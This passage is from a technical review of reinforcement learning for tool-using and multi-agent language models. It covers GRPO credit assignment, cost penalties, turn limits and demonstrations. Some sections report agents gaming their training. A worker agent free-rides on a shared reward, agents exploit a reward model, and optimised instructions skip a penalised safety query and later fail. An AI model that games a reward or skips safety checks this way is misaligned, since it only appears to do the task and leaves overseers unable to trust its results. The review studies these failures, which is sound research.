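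Their second system shows the opposite shortcut, in which a model ignores what its tool returns. One 3B model writes a search query, a search engine retrieves a passage, and another 3B model, the Reader, uses it to answer a yes-or-no question. The researchers tested the Reader by altering the passages. For example, when the question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state, they changed Mount Diablo's location from California to Nevada. The Reader gave the answer implied by the altered passage 86% of the time before reinforcement learning and 54% of the time afterwards, barely above the 51% expected if it ignored passages altogether.

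Role Anchor kept this figure at 87% but lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. In a separate test of different penalty strengths, accuracy was 41% with the weakest penalty and 34% with none. Differences of this size are uncertain because the test had only 176 questions, and the version without a penalty scored 45% in the main experiment.

Whether role drift is a failure depends on why the designer split the work. Someone who cares only about accuracy could drop the Solver and let the 7B model answer alone, although Cao and colleagues do not report how well that would work. Splitting the work makes sense when cheaper models can handle the parts in parallel or when someone needs to check each step, and planted answers defeat both purposes. A Reader that relies on memory also becomes unreliable when the documents change.

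*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a case where such a shortcut failed. The experiment optimised the agents' written instructions rather than the model's weights, so it is only an analogy to reinforcement learning. Two agents each choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by making a query that carries a penalty. During optimisation, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. The optimiser raised team success for the model Muse Spark 1.1 from 22.2% to 100%, while the query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%, because the new instructions relied on the link between value and danger. With the same instructions, success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the link, and to zero when the unsafe option had the lowest value. Skipping the queries was the best policy under the original conditions,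 and a test under those conditions would not have revealed the problem.

### Lazy agents

Work can also shift from one agent to another when both are the same model. Zhang's survey of multi-agent training lists "free-riding" as a recurring failure. When a team shares one reward, an agent that contributes almost nothing gets the same credit as the others.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this in ReMA, an existing system for mathematics. Two copies of one model take turns as planner and worker. The planner (the "meta-thinking agent") breaks down the problem and monitors progress, and the worker (the "reasoning agent") does the calculations. The copies share weights and differ only in their prompts, and every turn receives the same credit from the final result.

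The researchers measured an agent's influence by hiding one of its steps from the model and checking how much the predictions for the next step changed. In a 7B model, the worker's influence rose slightly at first, then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew. In a typical failure, the question asked how many ways the letters of ELLIPSE can be arranged. The planner noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The worker returned a blank message, then repeated 2,520 when the planner declared the task finished. A worker that did its own counting might well have found the right answer, 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260.

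Unlike in the other cases, training did little to improve the team's scores. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the team scored 75.0% before training and 74.4% after, a difference of three problems. Its average over seven benchmarks rose from 50.2% to 52.0%, but a single agent trained with ordinary GRPO averaged 55.1%. Telling the agents to avoid trivial responses raised the MATH500 score only to 75.6%.

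Zhang and colleagues blame the training formula, which divides each rollout's contribution by its number of turns. Suppose two rollouts begin the same way and both succeed, one after two turns and the other after four. Each turn counts for 1/2 in the shorter rollout and 1/4 in the longer one, so the choice that led to the shorter rollout receives roughly twice the reinforcement. Rollouts with a lazy agent had fewer turns during the first 20 training steps, so this weighting would favor them.

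The argument holds for successful rollouts but not for failed ones. Zhang and colleagues write that a short failure receives a smaller penalty than a long one, but their formula implies the reverse, because the same division gives each turn of a short failure a larger penalty. The rule therefore favours short successes and long failures. It would encourage laziness mainly where the planner can often solve the problem alone, which is plausible for much of the mathematics in this experiment.

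Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division, rewards steps that influence what follows, and lets the worker discard its earlier output and start again. Both agents' influence grew under this method. The 7B team averaged 58.4% over the seven benchmarks, above the single agent's 55.1%, and a 14B team scored 62.5% against 58.1%. On Olympiad Bench, restoring the division lowered the 7B team's score from 52.3% to 47.9%, and removing the influence reward lowered it to 45.3%. These results suggest that the agents could have shared the work better than they did under the original training, though Dr. MAMR also benefited from supervised examples that showed the worker when to restart.

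The original training also broke down. The 7B team's reward fell to zero after about 150 steps, and a 3B team collapsed after 20. Scoring every turn with a separate reward model made training worse, and that run collapsed within about 30 steps, probably because the agents learned to exploit the reward model.

Other methods try to give each agent its own credit. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) bases each agent's training signal on its marginal contribution to the joint result. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a system for research tasks in which a judge rates each sub-agent's report without seeing the final answer. The judge rates misleading reports as harmful, while a sub-agent whose report is neutral still learns from the team's result.

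But individual credit may not be necessary. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective advantage, and the agents still learn distinct roles and a hierarchy. It also cites earlier research in which agents playing hide-and-seek divided up the work under a team reward. Free-riding is therefore possible under a shared reward, but not inevitable. Unlike ReMA's agents, Avalon-M1's specialists stay active throughout a task and talk to one another, though this may not be why it succeeds.

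### What the cases have in common

None of the main training runs in these studies penalised the model for calling a tool or another agent, as xRouter's reward did, so such a penalty can't be the whole explanation for simple pipelines. If the answer is the same, an outcome reward is the same whether or not the model zooms, batches its calls or leaves the work to its partner. The reward therefore doesn't preserve these behaviours when another routine is easier to carry out.

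The models also had these behaviours before training. Mini-o3 zoomed in during a fifth of its rollouts, and ReMA's worker contributed substantially. These cases show that reinforcement learning can make a model lose a behaviour it already has. They are weaker evidence about whether reinforcement learning can discover a complex workflow that the model has never tried, which is the harder problem Qian and colleagues describe.

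Narrower tool use did more harm in some cases than in others. Mini-o3 gained almost nothing when a bonus made it zoom every time, and a model that sends its calls one by one mostly wastes time. The Decomposer's shortcut made the system much more accurate but sacrificed the division of labour. The lazy-agent study was the only one in which a team that shared the work more evenly clearly outscored both the lazy team and a single agent.

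The cases also need different measurements. Counting calls showed the decline in zooming, and counting calls per message showed the habit of making one at a time. To find the Reader that ignored its passages and the worker that repeated the planner's answer, researchers changed or hid an intermediate result and checked whether the next step changed with it. Neither count would have revealed these failures, because the calls still took place.

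## Why training seldom samples complex strategies, and what demonstrations change

Reinforcement learning can directly strengthen only actions that the policy samples. Mini-o3 already zoomed in on images before Kim and colleagues began to train it, so training could strengthen or weaken that behavior. If an orchestrator has never divided a question among several models and doesn't try it in a rollout, that workflow earns no reward, however well it would have worked.

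### How often a complex workflow appears

Suppose the richer treatment of the electricity question depends on four unusual choices: starting two searches at once, giving the extraction to a cheap model, moving to a stronger model when the units come back mixed, and searching again after checking the draft. If the policy makes each choice with probability 0.2, the complete workflow has a probability of 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 0.16%. The chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.0016)⁸, or about 1.3%, in a group of eight rollouts, and just under 10% in a group of 64.

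Because the probabilities multiply, modest changes in each one have a large effect. Doubling all four to 0.4 would make the workflow 16 times as common and put it in about 19% of groups of eight, while halving them to 0.1 would make it 16 times rarer. The calculation assumes that the choices are independent and that only the complete workflow raises the reward. A workflow is much easier to find if its parts are useful separately. For example, if the two simultaneous searches improve the answer by themselves, training can reinforce that choice first, which makes the full workflow more likely.

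In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of initial probability with a deliberately trivial task, rewarding a model only when it produced a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the task. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. These models also differ in size and generation, but the team varied the probability directly too. Models learned quickly after supervised fine-tuning on the quotation and failed after fine-tuning that suppressed it. A model starting at 0.5% could probably still learn the task with a longer run or larger groups, since one rollout in 200 should contain the quotation.

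Clay and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning could teach behaviour the model almost never produced at the start if they gave partial credit for text that resembled the quotation. Partial credit is harder to design for an orchestrator, because the developer often doesn't know which workflow is best and so can't measure how close a rollout came to it.

### How slowly a rare strategy grows

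Even a strategy that does appear in rollouts gains ground slowly while it is rare. Consider a policy that chooses a complex strategy with probability x and a simple one with probability 1 − x. A softmax function computes x from two scores, z_c for the complex strategy and z_s for the simple one:

x = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_c) + e^(z_s))

Suppose the complex strategy earns D more reward on average. The expected reward is then the simple strategy's reward plus xD. A small increase in z_c raises x at the rate x(1 − x), so the gradient of the expected reward is x(1 − x)D for z_c and −x(1 − x)D for z_s. Gradient ascent moves the scores at these rates, and the gap between them grows at 2x(1 − x)D. Translating the gap back into a probability adds another factor of x(1 − x):

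dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)²D

The growth rate is 0.125D at x = 0.5 but only about 0.0002D at x = 0.01, which is roughly 640 times slower. Growth is slow at small x because the policy seldom tries the complex strategy and because a softmax probability near zero barely moves when its score changes. Solving the equation shows that when a strategy climbs from 1% to 50%, it spends about 88% of that time getting to 10%. If a developer stops the run during that stretch, the complex strategy will seem to have no advantage.

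GRPO partly compensates for rarity. A lone success in a group of eight has an advantage of √7, about 2.65, compared with 1 when half the group succeeds. But the complex strategy gets this larger advantage only if one of the eight rollouts uses it and the other seven fail. If six of the seven simple rollouts also succeed, its advantage is only 0.38. Even if the complex strategy always succeeds and the simple one always fails, x grows about 450 times more slowly at x = 0.01 than at x = 0.5, on average over groups of eight. At x = 0.01, 92% of groups contain no complex rollout, so all eight rollouts fail and the advantages are zero.

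A model with only two scores is a crude simplification of a language model. In a real language model, actions share weights, so learning to escalate on one question can make escalation more likely on another. A rare strategy may therefore become common faster than the equation predicts, and it may also become rarer faster when it fails.

### Strategies that lose before they win

The equation treats D as fixed, but a model often carries out an unfamiliar workflow badly and needs practice to improve. It asks vague sub-questions, misses errors in the replies, or merges the replies incorrectly.

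Suppose the simple pipeline succeeds 60% of the time, while the complex workflow's success rate rises linearly from 40% when the model hardly ever uses it to 90% when the model always uses it. Then D = −0.2 + 0.5x, which is negative below x = 0.4. A policy that starts by using the complex workflow 1% of the time stops using it and settles at 60% success. A policy that starts at 50% uses it increasingly often and reaches 90% success. The simple pipeline is a local optimum even though the complex workflow succeeds 1.5 times as often once the model has mastered it. Training longer from the 1% start only makes the policy favor the simple pipeline more strongly.

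The example exaggerates the trap by making the model's skill at a strategy depend on its current use of that strategy. A model that remembers what it learned from a few early attempts might cross the threshold later, and it can pick up some of the necessary skills from other tasks. Training can also overcome a bad start. Router-R1 learned to make several calls even though splitting up questions had hurt its untrained models.

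Evidence from visual agents fits the idea that models get too little practice where a tool could help most. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) reports that training a model to zoom mainly reduced the errors the tool caused on questions the model could already answer, and did less to help it correct its failures. Of 370 questions that one model persistently got wrong with or without the tool, it didn't call the tool on 271. Some of those questions may have been too hard even with a good crop, but training can't show whether zooming would help if the model never tries it.

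### Whether reinforcement learning finds new strategies

Researchers disagree about how much the starting model limits what training can discover. Some think reinforcement learning only *sharpens* the model, making its occasional solutions reliable without adding new ones. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that trained models scored higher at small k but their base models caught up or overtook them at large k, which suggests that the base models could already produce the solutions.

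Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, extended the test to tool use. They compared 14 base models with the versions their developers had trained further, and gave the base models a simple prompt and a lenient parser for tool calls. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the base version of Gemma-4-31B solved over 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while the trained version solved 56%. In 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark, the base model gained more from having 128 attempts than the trained version did.

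This comparison covers everything developers did after pre-training, including supervised fine-tuning, so it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. But Oh and colleagues found a similar downside when they ran reinforcement learning themselves on single domains.

Many earlier reports of base models overtaking trained ones rest on weak statistics. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) re-examined nine public models trained on checkable problems. Only one reliably beat its base model with few attempts and reliably lost to it with many, and that result was narrow. None did after a correction for testing multiple models. Limits on response length also distorted the results, because they cut off the base models' answers more often.

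With a longer limit and 1,060 new competition problems, Yang found real crossovers in two 1.5B models between about 10 and 60 attempts, but the results did not support a loss in two 7B models. In four controlled GRPO runs from one 1.5B model, the trained model fell behind near 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout.

Training made hard problems easier on average. The losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model could solve but on which the trained model settled on one wrong answer. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one model solved the first in 105 attempts and the second in none. Sharpening can therefore eliminate a workable strategy on one problem while strengthening an equally rare one on another.

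Some of the evidence for sharpening is less clear. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, trained a 1B model on school mathematics. Its accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, which they attribute to sharpening because the untrained model could already solve 94.5% of the problems within 256 attempts. But the trained model could solve 96.9% within 256 attempts, so it did not lose coverage. The benchmark also leaves little room for new strategies to show up, because the untrained model could already solve nearly all of it.

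By contrast, *AuXSpec* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning greatly expanded the set of problems that a 27B model could solve when writing formal specifications for programs. Within 256 attempts, the trained model solved 96.3% of 300 problems, compared with 85.7% for the supervised model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the supervised model did not, and missed one that the supervised model solved. However, supervised fine-tuning can itself narrow the range of problems a model can solve, so the base model might have been able to solve some of those 33.

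In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model with a search tool on 200 questions, either by GRPO or by imitating expert rollouts for the same questions. They then tested both trained agents and the base model on 100 questions that required one search to find out what to search for next. Within 64 attempts at each question, the GRPO agent solved 81, the base model 77 and the agent trained by imitation 73.

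The GRPO agent's lead over the base model is weak evidence, since it comes from five questions that only the GRPO agent solved and one that only the base model solved. The contrast with imitation is stronger evidence, at nine questions to one. On a single attempt, the GRPO agent was slightly less accurate than the base model (33.5% against 36.3%), the opposite of what sharpening would produce. But it had not learned longer workflows, as both models gained almost nothing from more than two rounds of search. Zhai and colleagues conclude that GRPO mostly shifted probability among strategies the base model already had.

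The best evidence for new strategies comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on artificial rules for rewriting strings, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. A rule might, for example, replace "dff" with "b". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single symbol, and GRPO rewarded it only for well-formed output that ended in the right symbol. On the harder problems, the ordinary solution of applying one rule at a time was too long for the 256-token limit.

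At first the model mostly improved at applying single rules. Around iteration 5,000 it began to merge successive rules into one valid step, and by about iteration 12,500 these merged steps outnumbered single-rule steps. Later it learned to apply several independent rules at once. On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. The result was similar for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits.

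This refutes the strict claim that reinforcement learning never builds new procedures, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Most training problems were easy enough for the model to practise single rules first, and the token limit made the old routine fail on the hard ones. An orchestrator whose single call usually succeeds has no such pressure to change its routine. The study also doesn't show that an outcome reward leads to longer workflows, because the new strategies were shorter than the old one and the "parallel" steps were single lines of text rather than simultaneous calls to other models.

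Pass@k alone can't settle the dispute, because success over many attempts is an imperfect measure of what a base model can do, as *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns, and a lucky final answer counts even when the reasoning is wrong. But several of the studies agree that the starting model matters. In the rewriting experiment, new strategies emerged only if pre-training had taught the model to chain rules together. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in chess, where models with more pre-training improved faster under reinforcement learning. This suggests that an orchestrator can learn to assemble an unfamiliar workflow through training if it already performs the parts fairly well and if tasks reward the intermediate stages.

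### When the rollouts stop differing

As training makes a policy more consistent, GRPO has fewer differences in score to learn from. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, all eight members of a group get the same score with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% when p is 0.5, but 43% when p is 0.9 and 92% when p is 0.99. The last two percentages also apply to hard questions with success rates of 0.1 and 0.01.

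Oh and colleagues measured this shift on WebShop. The base version of Gemma-4-31B failed every attempt on 12.4% of tasks and did not succeed in every attempt on any task. The trained version failed all 128 attempts on 44% of tasks and succeeded in all 128 on 26%. Further GRPO training would get almost no signal from those 70% of tasks, and DAPO would discard most of their groups.

Falling entropy also makes complex workflows rarer, because it lowers the probability of each unusual choice in the chain. An entropy bonus can slow the decline, as it did for the visual agent that answered more accurately but still gave up zooming. Oh and colleagues propose a more targeted method, which estimates how hard each question is and samples more randomly on hard questions and less randomly on easy ones. In two agent environments, models trained this way solved more tasks both on a single attempt and over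 repeated attempts.

More random sampling helps most when a useful choice is uncommon but still likely enough to turn up. It can't show the model when to make that choice, and it also produces more malformed calls and pointless detours. To find a four-step workflow, the model must make four sensible deviations from its usual behavior in the same rollout.

### What demonstrations add

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a workflow before the model samples it by chance, which is why Qian and colleagues recommended it for xRouter. In the two-strategy equation, raising the complex strategy's share from 1% to 20% makes it grow about 260 times faster, provided that D is positive. But in the practice example, 20% is below the 40% threshold, so demonstrations must also improve the model's execution, or training will remove the workflow again.

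The demonstrations should therefore be successful ones. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) tested training on varied problem-solving approaches that all led to wrong answers. Models given this training before reinforcement learning did worse on all six benchmarks than models that went straight to reinforcement learning. For tool use, the survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that complete, real rollouts work better as starting data than synthetic ones assembled from parts.

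Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOrch*, tested demonstrations of complex workflows. They took 3,000 automated business procedures, many with branches, loops and error handling, and used supervised training to teach five models to write the full procedure from a description. Each model had to write the whole procedure before it ran and could make no decisions during the run. They then applied GRPO to the supervised models. The figures below give orchestration accuracy on separate procedures. This score combines how closely the run matched a reference with whether it made the right changes in the simulated business software.

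| Model | Untrained | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8% | 25.5% | 27.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 4.1% | 19.9% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 12.7% | 19.6% | 19.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 14.3% | 17.9% | 21.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning helped all five models, and GRPO further improved accuracy for three. Under a stricter measure, which requires the final output and all side effects to be correct, GRPO helped only two, one of them by just 0.03 points.

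Part of the supervised gain probably came from learning the format. The share of runs that produced no scorable output fell from 44% to 17% for Qwen3.8-27B, and in a separate experiment without training, most of the benefit of revising workflows came from repairing invalid ones. The GRPO reward compared each workflow with a reference instead of running it. These results show that models can learn to write complex workflows from examples, but not how later training with an outcome reward would affect those workflows.

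A workflow written in advance can branch on results, but the model can't reconsider its plan when something unexpected happens. In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations to teach an orchestrator to react to such events. Their system, HALO, translates a planning problem from ordinary language into formal language and runs a conventional planning program to solve it. When that fails, the orchestrator reads the error messages and picks one of 21 tools, some of them language models, to repair the formal problem or the plan. It repeats this until a checking program accepts the plan or the budget runs out.

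Mangannavar and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the teacher. They kept only its rollouts that ended in a valid plan, made variants of them, and trained an 8B model to predict the teacher's choice at each step. Three fixed rules made about 35% of decisions, covering obvious cases such as a syntax error.

HALO solved 94.9% of tasks on PlanBench, a planning benchmark, and GPT-5-mini solved 91.6%. On a set of scheduling and travel problems, the scores were 88.8% and 51.5%. HALO also needed fewer repair steps and cost $0.004 per task instead of about $0.20. The researchers attribute HALO's lead over its teacher, GPT-5-mini, to removing failed rollouts and to the fixed rules. Both explanations are plausible, but the main comparison combines the two changes, so we can't tell from it how much the learned choices contributed, especially to the 37-point gap on the scheduling and travel problems.

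HALO shows that a small model can learn to choose its next step based on an intermediate result, which xRouter did not learn to do. HALO had no reinforcement learning stage, and its workflows averaged only two to three repair steps. Mangannavar and colleagues acknowledge that imitation limits the model to patterns the teacher uses, and they suggest reinforcement learning to overcome that limit.

### Supervision during reinforcement learning

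Demonstrations given before reinforcement learning may also fail to keep it stable. Hao and colleagues studied a training breakdown and traced it to the special tokens for tool calls and message endings. Reinforcement learning had raised the probability of these tokens until they appeared in the wrong places. They then compared several ways of adding correct examples. The first two columns below give average accuracy on multi-turn tool use, and the last gives the 1.5B model's accuracy on a different benchmark with unfamiliar tasks and an unfamiliar call format.

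| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B, new tasks and format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% | 26.0% |
| SFT only | 16.8% | 20.0% | 0% |
| GRPO only | 0% | 1.5% | 24.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 17.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO with correct rollouts added to each group | 1.5% | 0% | 25.8% |
| GRPO alternating with SFT on failed questions | 20.0% | 23.3% | 8.8% |
| The same, with written feedback on attempts | 25.8% | 19.5% | 12.0% |

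Among the methods that included GRPO, only the two alternating ones worked well for both models. Whenever every rollout for a question failed, Hao and colleagues added the correct solution to the next round of supervised fine-tuning. The model could then learn from questions where GRPO gave no training signal because all the advantages were zero. In the last method, the model also learned from another model's written comments on its attempts. Placing correct rollouts directly in the GRPO groups did not work, perhaps because they were too unlike what the policy would have written.

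The final column shows that every method that included supervised fine-tuning did worse than the untrained model once the tasks and format changed. With unfamiliar tasks but the familiar format, the version with written feedback scored 25.8%, closer to the untrained model's 31.6%. Much of the drop therefore came from overfitting to the format. Both models were very small, and larger ones may need less protection. The study measured whether the calls were correct but didn't measure whether the models chose richer workflows.

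### Whether the demonstrated workflow survives

Demonstrations can introduce a new pattern but reduce variety. In the search experiment by Zhai and colleagues, the base model produced an average of 40 different search sequences in 64 attempts at a question, compared with about 45 for the GRPO agent and 15 for the supervised agent. The supervised agent solved three new questions but failed seven that the base model could solve. If the demonstrated routine is wrong for a task, reinforcement learning then has fewer alternatives to try. Examples of one elaborate workflow may therefore only replace a simple fixed routine with a complicated one.

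Whether a model keeps a demonstrated strategy during reinforcement learning depends on the reward. In *AgentOrch*, the reward measured how similar the workflows were to the demonstrated kind, and GRPO preserved or improved them. Mini-o3 had also learned to zoom before it was trained on spatial questions, but the reward in that training covered only the answer, and the model nearly stopped zooming. Qwen3-1.7B also lost its demonstrated tool use, but because its output broke down.

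*Select and Improve* (2026) gives the clearest account of which reasoning patterns survive when training rewards correct answers. Its models had learned more than one pattern before reinforcement learning and were then trained on two kinds of mathematical problem, each suited to a different pattern. The share of each pattern came to match the share of problems it suited, whether the mix was 50–50, 75–25 or 90–10. The models had learned to choose between the patterns and kept even the less common one.

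None of these studies demonstrates a complex orchestration workflow to a model, then trains the model on final results alone and tracks how often it still uses the workflow. If orchestrators behave like the models in *Select and Improve*, they should keep using a demonstrated workflow on tasks where it earns more reward than a single call and stop using it elsewhere. If one call is enough for 90% of the training questions, the workflow's share should fall to about 10%, which would be a sign of good judgement.

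## How cost penalties and step limits favour short runs

Whether a model keeps a complex workflow depends on how much reward the workflow earns, and a price on calls reduces that reward. Qian and colleagues trained xRouter with the reward

R = S × (K − λC)

where S is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, K is a fixed bonus for success, C is the total cost of the calls, and λ is the strength of the cost penalty. For some values of K and λ, the simple routine that xRouter settled on is the best policy available.

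### When extra calls pay for themselves

Suppose a simple pipeline succeeds with probability p_simple at cost C_simple, and a complex strategy succeeds with probability p_complex at cost C_complex. Their average rewards are p_simple(K − λC_simple) and p_complex(K − λC_complex). Provided that K is larger than λC_complex, the complex strategy earns more only if

p_complex / p_simple > (K − λC_simple) / (K − λC_complex)

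As an invented example, let K be 10, and suppose the simple strategy has a cost of 1 and a success rate of 80%, while the complex strategy has a cost of 3 and a success rate of 88%. At λ = 1, the right-hand side is 9/7, or about 1.29, so the complex strategy would need a success probability above 1.03, which is impossible. At λ = 0.2, the right-hand side is 9.8/9.4, so a success rate above 83.4% is enough, and the complex strategy has the higher expected reward, 8.27 compared with 7.84. The two strategies break even at a λ of about 0.43.

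The condition depends on the ratio of the success rates, so the same eight-point improvement matters more on hard questions. At λ = 1, a complex strategy that raised success from 20% to 28% would earn a higher reward than the simple pipeline, because it needs only 25.7%. Once the simple pipeline succeeds more than 78% of the time, no strategy that costs three times as much can earn a higher reward. This kind of reward therefore discourages extra calls mainly on questions that a single call usually answers.

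The strength of xRouter's penalty is unclear, because only the ratio of λ to K matters and Qian and colleagues give no value for K. They also describe normalising the costs as optional. If K was 1 and costs were in dollars, even the highest setting, λ = 3, would have cut the reward by only about 1% for a typical GPT-5-mini answer to a graduate-level science question, and by about 10% for a GPT-5 answer. With normalised costs and the same λ, a second call could have reduced the expected reward on almost every question.

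### Why a tiny penalty can push at full strength

Even a small λ can have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group succeed, six at cost 1 and two at cost 3. Their rewards are K − λ and K − 3λ, with a mean of K − 1.5λ and a standard deviation of 0.87λ. Subtracting the mean removes K, and dividing by the standard deviation removes λ. The six lower-cost rollouts therefore get an advantage of +0.58 and the other two get −1.73, whether λ is 1 or 0.001.

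GRPO would give the same advantages if the six rollouts with the smaller penalty had succeeded and the other two had failed. The update therefore treats a correct answer with the larger penalty in this group as if it were wrong. *When Should a VLM Look?* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the size of the penalty cancels out in this way for agents penalized a fixed amount per zoom. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about penalties on the length of a model's reasoning.

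If one of the six short rollouts instead gives a wrong answer, the gap between right and wrong accounts for most of the standard deviation. With K = 10 and λ = 0.2, the two long rollouts then get an advantage of +0.29. With λ = 1 they get −0.13, although both are correct. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes this problem for length penalties, where the longer correct answers can get negative advantages when 15 of 16 answers are correct.

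All-correct groups can reverse the direction of training. At λ = 0.2, the complex strategy in the example earns more reward on average, so training should make it more common. In a group of six simple and two complex rollouts, with success rates of 80% and 88% as before, all eight succeed about 20% of the time. Averaged over all combinations of successes and failures, the advantage of a complex rollout is −0.26, so GRPO would make the better strategy rarer. If the all-correct groups contributed nothing, the average would be +0.09.

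DAPO's filter removes these groups if it works by correctness, as in the original method, and Chang and colleagues prefer DAPO to GRPO for this reason. But Kim and colleagues describe the filter as rejecting groups in which all rewards are identical. The two rules are the same when the reward depends only on the answer, but they differ when the reward also includes a price. The all-correct group above has two different rewards, so a filter based on identical rewards keeps it. The xRouter paper does not specify which rule its version of DAPO used, so the cancellation may or may not have affected that experiment.

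Other repairs change the division by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") omits it, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies as its essential difference from GRPO. *EIBench* (2026), which trains models for emotional conversations, sets a minimum standard deviation so that nearly tied rewards don't produce large advantages. Peng and colleagues calculate separate advantages for the answer and the penalty, and divide only the answer's advantage by its standard deviation. The table shows the effects of these repairs on the all-correct group at λ = 0.2, with rewards rescaled so that an unpenalized success is worth 1.

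| Method | Cheap success | Expensive success |
|---|---|---|
| Division by the standard deviation | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Division with a minimum of 0.15 | +0.07 | −0.20 |
| No division, or a separate price term | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Filtering by correctness | no update | no update |

Filtering discards the questions the model answers most reliably, which is a drawback for developers who want to save money, because those are the questions where cutting calls is safest. Leaving out the division keeps those questions and gives the cost penalty its intended weight.

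### Pressure without a price

Training can also favour short runs when tool calls are not penalised. One suspected cause is that GRPO averages the loss within each rollout. Like the division by turns in the lazy-agent study, this averaging reinforces short successes more than long ones and weakens the penalty for long failures. *What Broke & Why* warns that the weaker penalty can reward rambling.

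These two effects cancel on average if both workflows succeed equally often and length is unrelated to success within each. If the longer workflow is better, length averaging weakens its reinforcement but does not reverse it. Length averaging is therefore a weak explanation by itself, which fits the fact that the visual agent stopped zooming even after Kim and colleagues corrected for length. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found little effect on accuracy from removing both length averaging and division by the standard deviation. After 80 steps on school mathematics, a one-billion-parameter model trained without either scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% with standard GRPO. That experiment was short and did not measure tool use.

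Limits on turns and tokens are a more serious problem. When a rollout reaches the limit without an answer, training usually scores it as a failure. If the software stops a fifth of the complex runs in the earlier example before they finish, their success rate falls from 88% to about 70%, below the simple pipeline's 80%, even though nothing is wrong with the strategy.

Lai, Li and colleagues (2026) saw this effect in *Mini-o3* while training the zooming agent that Kim and colleagues later used. They allowed six turns per rollout, and early in training more than 20% of rollouts hit the limit on turns or total context. These rollouts scored zero, so GRPO made all their steps less likely, including sensible zooms, and the model learned to answer early.

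Slow or unreliable tools have a similar effect. Suppose the simple pipeline makes one call and the complex strategy makes three, each call fails 5% of the time, and any failed call ruins the answer. The success rates fall to 76.0% for the simple pipeline and 75.4% for the complex strategy, which loses its lead. Retries help, but they take time and may use up turns. Qian and colleagues report that timeouts and rate limits disrupted xRouter's training, especially when many rollouts ran at once, but they did not measure whether this discouraged extra calls. They suggest training on stored model responses instead of live calls, which would also make training cheaper and easier to reproduce.

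### Leaving unfinished runs out of the update

Lai and colleagues addressed this by setting the advantage of every unfinished rollout to zero, so that it does not contribute to the update. On the hardest questions in their visual search benchmark, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 44.4%. Across the whole benchmark, the average number of turns in correct answers rose from 3.0 to 5.5.

The model also learned to work past the turn limit used in training. On the hardest questions, 14% of its correct answers took eight turns or more, compared with 1% for the model trained without this change. Its accuracy kept rising as the researchers raised the limit at test time from four turns to 32. *Video-o3* (2026) uses the same method for questions about long videos.

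The method does not remove all the pressure to finish early, because unfinished rollouts still count as zeros in the group's mean in the published formula. In a group with three correct answers, three wrong ones and two unfinished rollouts, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77, so the finished rollouts have a positive total advantage. Kim and colleagues' stricter exclusion would avoid this by leaving unfinished rollouts out of the advantage calculation altogether.

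A strategy that almost never finishes also gets no reinforcement, because ignoring an unfinished run removes its penalty without rewarding anything it did well. This may explain why Lai and colleagues' model learned to answer in a single turn when they allowed images of up to 12 million pixels, few of which fitted into its context. With a maximum of 2 million pixels, the model averaged 6.5 turns, and its accuracy on the hardest questions was 48.0%, compared with 36.1% at the higher limit. Alternatively, the larger images may have shown enough detail to make zooming seem unnecessary.

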